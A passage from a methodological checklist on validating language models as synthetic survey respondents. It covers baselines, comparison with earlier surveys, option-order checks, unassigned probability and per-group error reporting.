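2. **Score the uniform baseline.** Use the same questions and the same distance measure, and calculate the baseline separately for each group or country. For synthetic respondents, add independent draws from the real shares and a copula.

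3. **Score an earlier survey.** If people have answered the question before, use the old shares as the forecast. If only the national result is available, use it for every group. When either forecast beats the model on the held-out questions, there is no reason to prefer the model for similar ones.

4. **Change the order.** Reverse or rotate the answer options and, for synthetic respondents, the questions as well. If two orders give distributions that differ by more than twice the tolerable error, at least one of them must be too inaccurate to use.

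5. **Measure the unassigned probability.** For log-probabilities, report how much probability goes to tokens other than the options on each question. For written answers, report the share of unusable replies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed to return a valid distribution for 85% of World Values Survey requests, so a score based on the remaining 15% would mean little.

6. **Report results by group.** Give each group's error with its sampling error, and compare the gaps between groups with the real ones, using samples of similar size. A model that puts one group 10 points too high and an equally large group 10 points too low will get the overall share exactly right.
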